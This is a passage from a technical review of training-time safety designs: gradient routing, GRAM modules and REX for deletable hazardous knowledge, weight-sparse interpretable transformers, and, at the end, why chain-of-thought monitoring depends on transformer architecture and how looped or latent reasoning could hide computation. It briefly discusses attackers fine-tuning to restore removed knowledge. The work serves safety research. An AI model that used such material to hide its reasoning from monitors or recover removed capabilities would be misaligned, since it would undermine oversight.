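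When the researchers described in a sentence which concept the model should avoid, the model wrote about it more. Reversing the signal for the concept suppressed it much better, so a developer should test suppression separately.

A developer can check whether the decoder still uses the channel by measuring its loss on new documents with the correct signals, with signals from unrelated passages and with no signals. If the three losses are nearly the same, the decoder is not using the channel. Fine-tuning could weaken this dependence, so the developer should repeat the check after post-training, along with the attacks.

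## Modules that can be removed after training

A steering channel changes what a model writes about but leaves its knowledge in place. A developer who wants a model without virology can delete virology papers from the corpus, but then needs a second pretraining run to offer a version that knows virology. Several research groups have tried to get both versions from one run. They train on the full corpus but make the model store the sensitive material in a known set of parameters, which the developer can delete for most users and keep for others, such as a vetted laboratory.

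### Choosing which weights a document changes

Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. To control where knowledge goes, a developer can multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the document:

new *θ*ᵢ = old *θ*ᵢ − *η* *m*ᵢ *g*ᵢ.

Here *θ*ᵢ is a parameter, *g*ᵢ is its gradient, *η* is the learning rate and *m*ᵢ is the mask. Ordinary training sets every mask to 1. Suppose a shared parameter has a gradient of 0.4, a removable one has a gradient of 0.2, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the model trains on a virology paper, the developer sets the shared parameter's mask to 0 and the removable one's to 1. The shared parameter does not change, and the removable one falls by 0.02. The model still uses both to predict the paper's text, because the mask affects only the updates.

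*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach. In one demonstration, the researchers chose one number in the activations of the middle layers of a 303-million-parameter model. During training, whenever the next word was "California", they blocked the gradients through all the other numbers in those layers. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to the chosen number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed only "California". Raising that number made the model write about California.

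Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material "absorption". It matters because a developer never finds every document on a dangerous subject. If the developer only filters the data, the missed documents train the whole model. With absorption, much of what the model learns from those documents should end up in the removable part.

Cloud and colleagues make a capability removable by adding neurons to some layers, training the model from scratch while routing the target text to those neurons, and then deleting them. Very brief fine-tuning on other text repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. When only some of those stories were labeled, routing removed the topic better than any alternative they tried, including filtering.

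Selective Gradient Masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, is a stricter version of Cloud and colleagues' method. It reserves some attention heads and some feed-forward neurons (which process each word separately) in every layer. Cloud and colleagues block gradients partway through the network, which also disturbs what earlier layers learn and still lets the target text change some shared parameters. Selective Gradient Masking calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the shared parameters. The table compares the two methods. The forward pass makes the prediction, and the backward pass updates the parameters.

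| Text | Gradient routing, forward | Gradient routing, backward | Selective Gradient Masking, forward | Selective Gradient Masking, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole model | Original neurons in the chosen layers learn little or nothing, or even unlearn; the rest learns | Whole model | Only the removable part learns |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | Whole model learns | Whole model | Whole model learns |
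| Labelled as general | Whole model | Whole model learns | Removable part switched off | Everything else learns |

Switching off the removable part on general text teaches the rest of the model to manage without it.

Nothing in the unlabelled row determines where the model stores what it learns. Absorption probably happens because labelled examples have already made the removable part useful for the topic, so adjusting that part is the easiest way to predict similar text better. *Beyond Data Filtering* checked this on a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. With all masking turned off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the removable part than English text did.

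They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. When a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model without its removable part predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7 per cent, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same documents would have let in all 144 million tokens. Spanish is an easy case because it looks so different from English, whereas a paper on dangerous viruses shares most of its vocabulary with harmless medical writing.

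### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In a harder test, the researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7 per cent of the text as biology. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They compared this model with two trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without medicine, chemistry and earth science.

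The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of article equally well. A high figure is good for biology and bad for the other kinds.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Biology articles deleted | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Related sciences deleted too | 96% | 67% | −15% |

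Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept more of the related sciences than the strict one. It slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5 or 6 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models did better than an ordinary one on general knowledge because the compute freed by filtering was used to train them on more general articles. A developer who chose masking over the lighter filter would therefore give up more, about 14 per cent of effective compute on general knowledge.

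To test how hard it was to restore the models' biology knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after masking or the strict filter, and 85 million after the lighter filter. It took only 13 million after representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common post-hoc method that scrambles a finished model's activations on a topic.

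Part of that resistance came from the masked model being slightly worse in general. Compared with filtered models that had equal general knowledge, it resisted for about as long as the lightly filtered one. It also regained biology knowledge faster at first, so some of that knowledge was probably only superficially missing.

The method did badly at the other half of the task, providing a version that knows biology. With the removable part still in place, the model predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute. The removable part was small, and nothing else could learn from the labelled articles. Enlarging it and letting biology text update some shared weights cut this compute shortfall to 30 per cent, but also cut the shortfall after removal from 99 to 88 per cent, meaning that more biology knowledge remained. A developer who only wants the knowledge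 gone can use the stricter settings, but one who also wants to sell the knowledgeable version has to accept less complete removal.

### One module for each domain

GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is designed to provide both versions. Roland and colleagues add a small group of feed-forward neurons to every layer for each sensitive domain. If *h* is the input to that part of the layer, the output is

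core(*h*) + Σ *m*ᵢ × moduleᵢ(*h*),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off.

On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but it updates the rest of the model on only some batches (30 or 50 per cent in the main tests). On general text, the core makes the prediction and is updated. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is also switched on, so that the core learns to work with modules on or off. On unlabelled text, the whole model is active and all of it is updated.

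Roland and colleagues varied how often the core of a 26-million-parameter model learned from sensitive text, from never to always. Across that range, the compute ratio (the share of an ordinary training run needed to reach the same loss) rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for topics they kept, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for topics they removed. A little fine-tuning then raised the ratio for removed topics to 0.78 when the core had never learned from sensitive text, and to 0.97 when it always had, which made removal almost worthless in that case.

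That small model was trained on two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. With the dial at 30 per cent, it scored 0.95 on kept topics and 0.77 on removed ones, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for separate models trained on filtered data. Scores on removed topics are still fairly high because most of predicting a children's story doesn't depend on its topic. In one test story, a boy hears a whirring sound outside his home. The model continued with him meeting a small alien when the alien module was on, and seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

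The more realistic test used 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four domains. These were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM came close to five separately filtered models while using a fifth of their total training compute. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from a removed domain, GRAM resisted about as well as filtering, but most of the effect of a post-hoc unlearning method disappeared. An attacker with more data could recover more from any of them. (The four modules add almost 200 million parameters, so a company serving every version also needs more memory.)

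Each module can be on or off, so one training run with four modules gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations. GRAM was never trained with all four modules on, yet it predicted virology text as well with all four on as with only the virology module on.

Roland and colleagues also tested a 400-million-parameter model with the labels hidden on half the data. With every module deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which had to treat unlabelled documents as general text. GRAM was slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. They had to make the modules much smaller to get this result, so developers cannot assume that one module size will suit both good and poor labels.

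From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering, and models without a domain fell further behind ordinary models as size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language, while larger ones gain more from domain-specific material. They also point out that the trend is relative, since larger models still predict the removed domains better in absolute terms than smaller ones do. The largest two sizes had only one run each, and the filtered comparison covered only the version that keeps virology.

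One result at 5 billion parameters looked too good, and the researchers traced it to a change in their code. The smaller runs had added up gradients from several batches before each update, which let general text dilute what the modules learned. Fixing this in a 200-million-parameter model raised the compute ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but left removed ones at about 0.7, so a developer who tested the model only with its modules deleted would have missed the fault.

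### Modules or adapters

A simpler way to get several versions from one pretrained model is to filter out all the sensitive domains, pretrain on the rest, freeze the result and then train a small adapter for each domain. Roland and colleagues used LoRA adapters, which add small trainable matrices to the frozen ones, and gave them as many parameters as GRAM's modules.

In the 800-million-parameter test, the adapters matched GRAM. In two other tests, the two methods had different strengths. The table gives compute ratios. The 200-million-parameter figures come from a single run with the corrected code.

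| Model | Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 million parameters | GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 26 million parameters | LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 200 million parameters | GRAM | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.69 |
| 200 million parameters | LoRA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

LoRA removed more than GRAM and kept less, which makes sense because LoRA's frozen model never sees the sensitive text, while GRAM's core learns from some of it. Roland and colleagues also tried LoRA-style modules in GRAM and GRAM-style neurons as adapters. The results depended on how they trained the added parts and hardly at all on the parts' shape.

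GRAM did better than LoRA in two situations. Switching on all the LoRA adapters at once worsened performance in every domain, which didn't happen with GRAM's modules. And with half the labels missing, LoRA did no better at removal than filtering, because its base model had already been trained on the unlabelled documents. Roland and colleagues also say their main test suited LoRA, since each domain had little data and the model saw it only once. A small adapter might not have room for a much larger domain.

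However, a developer can retrain a bad adapter without repeating pretraining, whereas a bad GRAM module may mean pretraining the model again. A filtered model with adapters seems the better first choice when labels are reliable and the developer has only a few versions to serve. GRAM's extra complexity is easier to justify when labels are patchy or customers need many combinations of domains.

### Moving knowledge out of an existing model

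All of these methods have to start before the model has learned the sensitive material. In a finished model, nobody knows which parameters hold a given topic, so post-hoc unlearning relies on guesses about which ones to change. *LACUNA* (2026) tests these guesses by using masked training to put six groups of personal details into six separate sets of parameters, then checking whether unlearning methods change the right ones.

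In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge after pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each word. One of these models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. (The next section covers experts that people can interpret.)

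REX first finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. It copies them and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text runs without them. Extra losses train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

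The researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25 per cent. They also fine-tuned each version on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions that excluded life-science material. These are the scores for Qwen3.5.

| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU alone | 44.1% | 78.3% |
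| Copies deleted, no RMU | 62.9% | not reported |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, but with the copies put back during fine-tuning and deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. Putting the copies back lets new hazardous knowledge collect in parts that can be removed, but only someone who has the copies can do this. A member of the public who downloads the finished model can only fine-tune it as it is, so 63.0 per cent is the more relevant figure for an open release. That figure came from fine-tuning on harmless instructions, whereas an attacker would train on biology.

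The table also suggests that deleting the copies accounted for less than half of the total drop in score. Deletion lowered the score from 83.2 to 62.9 per cent, and RMU then lowered it to 32.4. Direct fine-tuning brought it back to almost exactly its level before RMU. The same thing happened with a second model, Intern-S2 (64.3 per cent before RMU and 64.6 after fine-tuning), but on Gemma 4 some of RMU's effect remained.

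Deleting the copies did remove biology capability. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2 instead hardly changed its biology score. General knowledge held up fairly well on Qwen3.5, whose MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent, with most of the loss in biology and health. REX is therefore useful to a developer who already has a model and controls its later training, but these results are weaker evidence that a public release would stay safe.

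### When the labels are wrong or late

A developer using GRAM has to decide before pretraining what is dangerous. If a new hazard turns up later, there is no module for it, and the developer has to either repeat pretraining or try something like REX, whose results are less durable.

Mistakes in the labels may also follow a pattern. In the half-labelled test, the documents that lost their labels were similar to those that kept them. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole type of document, such as forum posts that discuss a dangerous technique in slang. These posts might be so unlike the labelled papers that the module doesn't absorb them, which Roland and colleagues list as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment is slightly reassuring, since its labels came from a real classifier and articles on other subjects also contained some biology, but encyclopedia articles all have a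 similar style. A developer could test for the problem by hiding the labels on every forum post in a pilot run, then comparing the leakage with a run that hides the same number of labels at random.

Some dangerous knowledge may not be separable from useful knowledge. Making a vaccine and making a biological weapon both require understanding how viruses infect cells. Deleting a module that contains this shared knowledge takes it away from ordinary medical users, but storing it in the core instead means it remains after the module is deleted.

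### Will the knowledge stay out?

Nobody has yet reported turning a GRAM model into an assistant. Post-training could transfer some of the module's knowledge to the core, or make ordinary answers depend on a module that most users won't have. REX is the closest evidence, because Jin and colleagues trained their models to follow instructions. Their results suggest keeping the removable part in place during post-training and deleting it at the end. Even then, the biology score on Qwen3.5 rose by about 10 percentage points, so a developer would need to repeat the removal tests on the final assistant.

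Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM as preliminary. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well models predict text, which may not show whether someone could get useful help from them with a dangerous task.

A capable model might also work out what it was never taught. A reader of the LessWrong post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can do this and keep learning. The reply was that filtering faces the same problem, and that removal still helps because someone who has to give a model a lot of virology material before it can answer needs more compute, and a company running the model can spot that material and step in.

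Monitoring prompts for documents that supply the missing knowledge is a good defence for a model that stays on the company's servers. It is much weaker for a published model, because nobody is monitoring the prompts, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already answer questions about a paper when given its abstract. If a model can derive the missing knowledge from ordinary biology and chemistry, there may be no suspicious documents in the prompt, and the company would have to monitor the model's reasoning and answers instead.

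## Sparse weights and other readable components

A removable module controls what a model knows about a chosen subject but leaves the rest of the network as hard to understand as before. Some researchers want networks whose individual neurons and weights a person could read like lines of code. Ordinary training produces dense networks, in which almost every weight is in use. Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Each neuron also connects to thousands of others, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) points out, so tracing even a simple behaviour means following a huge number of connections.

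### Strong connections that do nothing useful

Even when neurons are clearer, the weights between them can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. The model's parts read from and add to a shared list of 256 numbers, called the residual stream. The vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so their directions in this list have to overlap. When training strengthens the link from one token to another, it also changes links between unrelated tokens.

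The researchers multiplied the model's matrices together to calculate the direct effect of each part on every other part, which gave about 331 million "virtual weights". In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN", but the largest direct link from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This link is an interference weight, a useless or harmful connection that exists only because the parts share a small space. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, but anyone who read the weights in order of size would conclude that the model predicts "utions".

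To reduce the number of virtual weights, Turner and colleagues then scored each one by how much it changed the model's predictions and deleted those with the lowest scores. Deleting 70 per cent raised the loss by only 0.01, and deleting 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15 per cent came to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of virtual weights, nearly half reduced the loss on average, so a better way of choosing which to delete probably wouldn't help much. The researchers think a different way of dividing the model into parts might leave fewer weights to read, but they have not found one.

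### Training with almost every weight at zero

The alternative is to limit the connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a model's weights to be exactly zero. If a neuron can read from only a few entries in the residual stream, spreading a concept over many entries uses up scarce connections, so training favours keeping each concept in one place.

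After every training step, the researchers kept the weights that were largest in magnitude in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix could keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05, the last three would become zero. A zeroed weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough. The models started out dense, and the share of nonzero weights fell gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. They also limited activations, more mildly, so that about one in four was nonzero.

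The models learned to predict Python code. Each also had one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to read because each entry concerns one pair of tokens, and it stores common pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to.

### Finding the part that does a task

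Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. A circuit is a set of nodes and the edges between them. A node is a single neuron, a single channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

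They gave every node an on/off switch and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + *λ* × number of nodes left on,

where *λ* sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the pretraining data, which is called mean-ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input, but later parts of the network still receive a typical value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. A model's interpretability score is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

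### A circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The remaining steps happen in one attention head, ten layers later. Each earlier token has a key, which affects how much attention it gets, and a value, which the head copies to the current token. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for the unfinished code `print("hello world`.

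| Token | Key: is this a quotation mark? | Share of attention | Value: which kind? | Amount copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `("` | 4 | 94.8% | +2 | +1.90 |
| `hello` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |
| `world` | 0 | 1.7% | 0 | 0 |

The positive total makes the model close the string with a double quote. If the string had opened with a single quote, the value would be −2 and the total −1.90, so the model would close it with a single quote.

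The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data, so their labels are fully accurate only for this task.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far, so two brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close very long nested lists properly. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about the complete model is better evidence for the explanation than a neat diagram of the circuit. The circuit was harder to isolate, though. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that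 anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

### What sparsity buys and what it costs

At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

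The benefits have so far been limited to small models. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still describes this as a challenge. Training on more text also tended to make the circuits larger even as it lowered the loss, which is a bad sign for long pretraining runs.

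Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Most of the other designs covered so far add a few per cent, or at worst waste part of a training run. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little time. The researchers expect better software and training methods to narrow the gap, but they argue that even a chip built for sparse models could not close it, because the wiring needed to connect any weight to any input takes up space.

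The team says in its online post about the paper that it will probably never be able to pretrain frontier models this way. Its main hope is to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn from it how language models work in general. One of the researchers adds, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that they accept the downside of having to pretrain a special model because doing so makes the circuits so clean.

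### Bridges to an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They connected the two models with "bridges", small networks trained to translate activations accurately in both directions before every attention and feed-forward step. During training, they also ran part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other, for example by starting in the dense model, crossing a bridge and finishing in the sparse one. They trained the sparse model and the bridges to make the combined output match the dense model's.

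A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, researchers changed the node for quotation mark type from double to single, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect in the right direction.

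Bridges let a developer pretrain the main model in the ordinary way, so they add no compute to that run. The sparse companion still needs a lot of compute, and Gao and colleagues suggest limiting it to a narrow but important subject, such as deception or refusals. Nobody has shown that this works, and their two bridge tests used a dense model with only four layers. A sparse companion could also match the dense model's output while computing it differently, so each explanation would need to be tested on the dense model.

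### Do small circuits describe the real model?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with small models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third task, only some sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task: predicting "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95 per cent accuracy. The sensible version, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. If a search can find a circuit for a task the model never learned, finding one is weak evidence of what the model does.

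Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can also get these right by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 attempts, 77 reached the target loss, and many of these found only this shortcut. The full model did not rely on the shortcut, since it got 81 per cent of sentences right when both names had the same gender.

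Drori blames the pruning method and says the results don't count against sparse training itself. Drori's version also set the unused nodes to zero. Mean-ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though they would have had around 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. This criticism doesn't affect the bracket prediction, because the researchers tested it on the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure is less secure, and someone should measure it again with a stricter method. One commenter on Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works for every choice.

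### Can people understand a single weight?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks altogether. They took one weight at a time and asked when it matters across all kinds of training text. First they set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 simple rules, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". The researchers then tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied:

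recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004, and restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.00004. The recovery, or the share of the rise that is undone, is 0.9. The researchers repeated the test with the weight restored everywhere else, which should give a recovery near zero if the rule is good. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 on the first test and at most 0.25 on the second, and it could apply to no more than half of the text.

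The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed on new text.

| Model | One new sample | Reliably, across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparse training raised the share of weights that counted as reliable about sixfold. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects on the loss counted as reliable.

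Still, even in the best model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of them may have a clear purpose that the rules couldn't express, since nearly all the rules depended on only one to three neighbouring words. A rule also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. But the method is good at showing that a label is too broad. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed simply to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had different roles, such as responding to one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

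### Making neurons compete

Researchers had tried cheaper ways to make parts of a network readable before this. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, observed that interpretability researchers are in the unusual position of designing the hardware they later have to reverse-engineer. They changed the function that determines how strongly each neuron fires:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

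where softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A signal spread over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore has a reason to give each concept its own neuron.

The share of neurons that people could quickly explain rose from 35 to 60 per cent, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. At first, the change hurt performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding layer normalisation, which rescales the neurons' output to a standard size. But this step can also restore a faint, spread-out signal to full strength. They found evidence that the model represented some features this way, which would make those features even harder to find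 than before. A developer could check for this by deleting the faint activations before the rescaling and measuring how much the loss rises.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, closed this loophole by keeping only the eight strongest of 8,192 neurons in each layer and setting the rest to zero. A language model described each of 100 neurons and used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate them. Its predictions were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model to reach that loss. The attention layers had no such limit, so some information may have moved there.

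The researchers also trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of these sparse layers. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". These results come from a five-layer model trained on children's stories. In larger models, ordinary neurons may be more useful than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in dense models describe the computation as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder.

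### Codebooks and word senses

*Codebook Features* (2023) describes a stricter limit on activations. A layer normally outputs a list of numbers that can take any values. A codebook replaces that list with a combination of a few entries from a fixed set learned during training. With 8 entries chosen from 10,000, for example, the layer's output can carry about 91 bits of information at each word. Researchers can look up where each entry appears and name it, and they can switch entries on to steer the model.

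Unlike the named concepts in Steerling-8B, codebooks don't require anyone to label anything in advance. Some detail is lost because the chosen entries only approximate the original activations. The researchers mostly put codebooks after either the attention heads or the feed-forward layers, so information can still pass freely through whichever part has no codebook. According to Gao, Meng and colleagues' survey, codebooks have been tested only on fairly small models and a few tasks, and how they behave in larger models is still unknown.

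Backpack models, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, make the meanings of words readable instead. As the survey explains, the model learns several fixed "sense vectors" for each word in its vocabulary. "Bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. The prediction comes from a weighted sum:

output = Σ *α*ᵢ × *v*ᵢ,

where each *v*ᵢ is a sense vector and *α*ᵢ, which can't be negative, is the weight it gets in the current context. A person can inspect what each sense contributes, or edit a sense vector and change its effect everywhere.

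Storing several vectors for each word takes extra parameters, and restricting the output to a sum limits what the last step can do. The harder part of understanding a sentence now lies in setting the weights *α*. If the model uses the money sense of "bank", the sum shows that it did, but finding out why requires interpreting the attention network that set the weights.

### Experts small enough to read

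In a mixture-of-experts model, anyone can check which experts the router picked, but this reveals little about what those experts did, because most experts are large dense networks.

*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron. The router picks groups of eight from a huge pool, and in the largest models it uses less than 0.1 per cent of the feed-forward parameters for each word. The neurons also lack the usual nonlinear step, so once the router has chosen, the rest of the layer's work is just multiplication and addition, which is much easier to analyse.

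Surprisingly, models with the new layers predicted text better than ordinary dense models at equal compute, across four training budgets. Putting the nonlinear step back made them worse. The new layers need more memory, though, because a model has to store a very large number of neurons that it rarely uses.

To see what the layers were doing, Schug trained a small model on children's stories and compared which neurons the router picked for different words. It picked similar sets of neurons for "Max" and other names, and for "dog" and other animals. But some words, such as "wore", had no obvious connection even to the words with the most similar sets. The layer's complexity has moved into the router, which now does all the nonlinear processing, and grouping similar choices doesn't explain how the router makes them.

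Among the designs in this section, these tiny experts look the most practical for a large run because they don't require extra compute. The evidence is still limited, since Schug's largest training budget was about one ten-thousandth of Steerling-8B's. Gao and colleagues would like to combine experts with sparse weights, which might make sparse models more efficient and help keep unrelated computations separate.

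## Keeping reasoning in readable text

Sparse weights are impractical for large models, but these models already write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. People or other models can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Models write it partly because their architecture gives them no other way to carry out a long calculation, so a different architecture could remove the need for it.

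### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all language models are transformers, in which each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model can use what lower layers computed for that token and for earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack or forward through the text, but not back down. Only the token the model has just produced returns to the bottom of the stack, as input for the next pass.

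Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and each step needs the result of the previous one. The model can't finish a 200-step calculation in one pass. It has to write down its results after steps 60, 120 and 180 and finish in a fourth pass, so a reader sees three intermediate results.

A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times before producing each token. Four loops allow 240 steps in a row, enough to solve the whole problem without writing any intermediate text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final list of activations back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand rounds allow 60,000 steps without any text. Each round can also pass on far more information than a token would, since a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of activations contains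 thousands of numbers.

### Measuring unseen computation

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two points that people can read, such as two tokens of text. Each operation can combine at most two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds (add two pairs at the same time, then add the results), and adding *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Counting layers is a cruder way to compare architectures because researchers disagree about what counts as a layer.

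One example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons each and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a function to each result, which takes 2 sequential operations. The second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds and applies the function, which takes 4 more. The output multiplies, then adds the products in two rounds, which takes another 3, so the depth is 9.

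Strictly, a model's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a giant table of answers would make any model look shallow. Nobody can find that circuit for a real model, so published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound rises from 4,490 at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times as many parameters. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the 27-billion-parameter model's bound.

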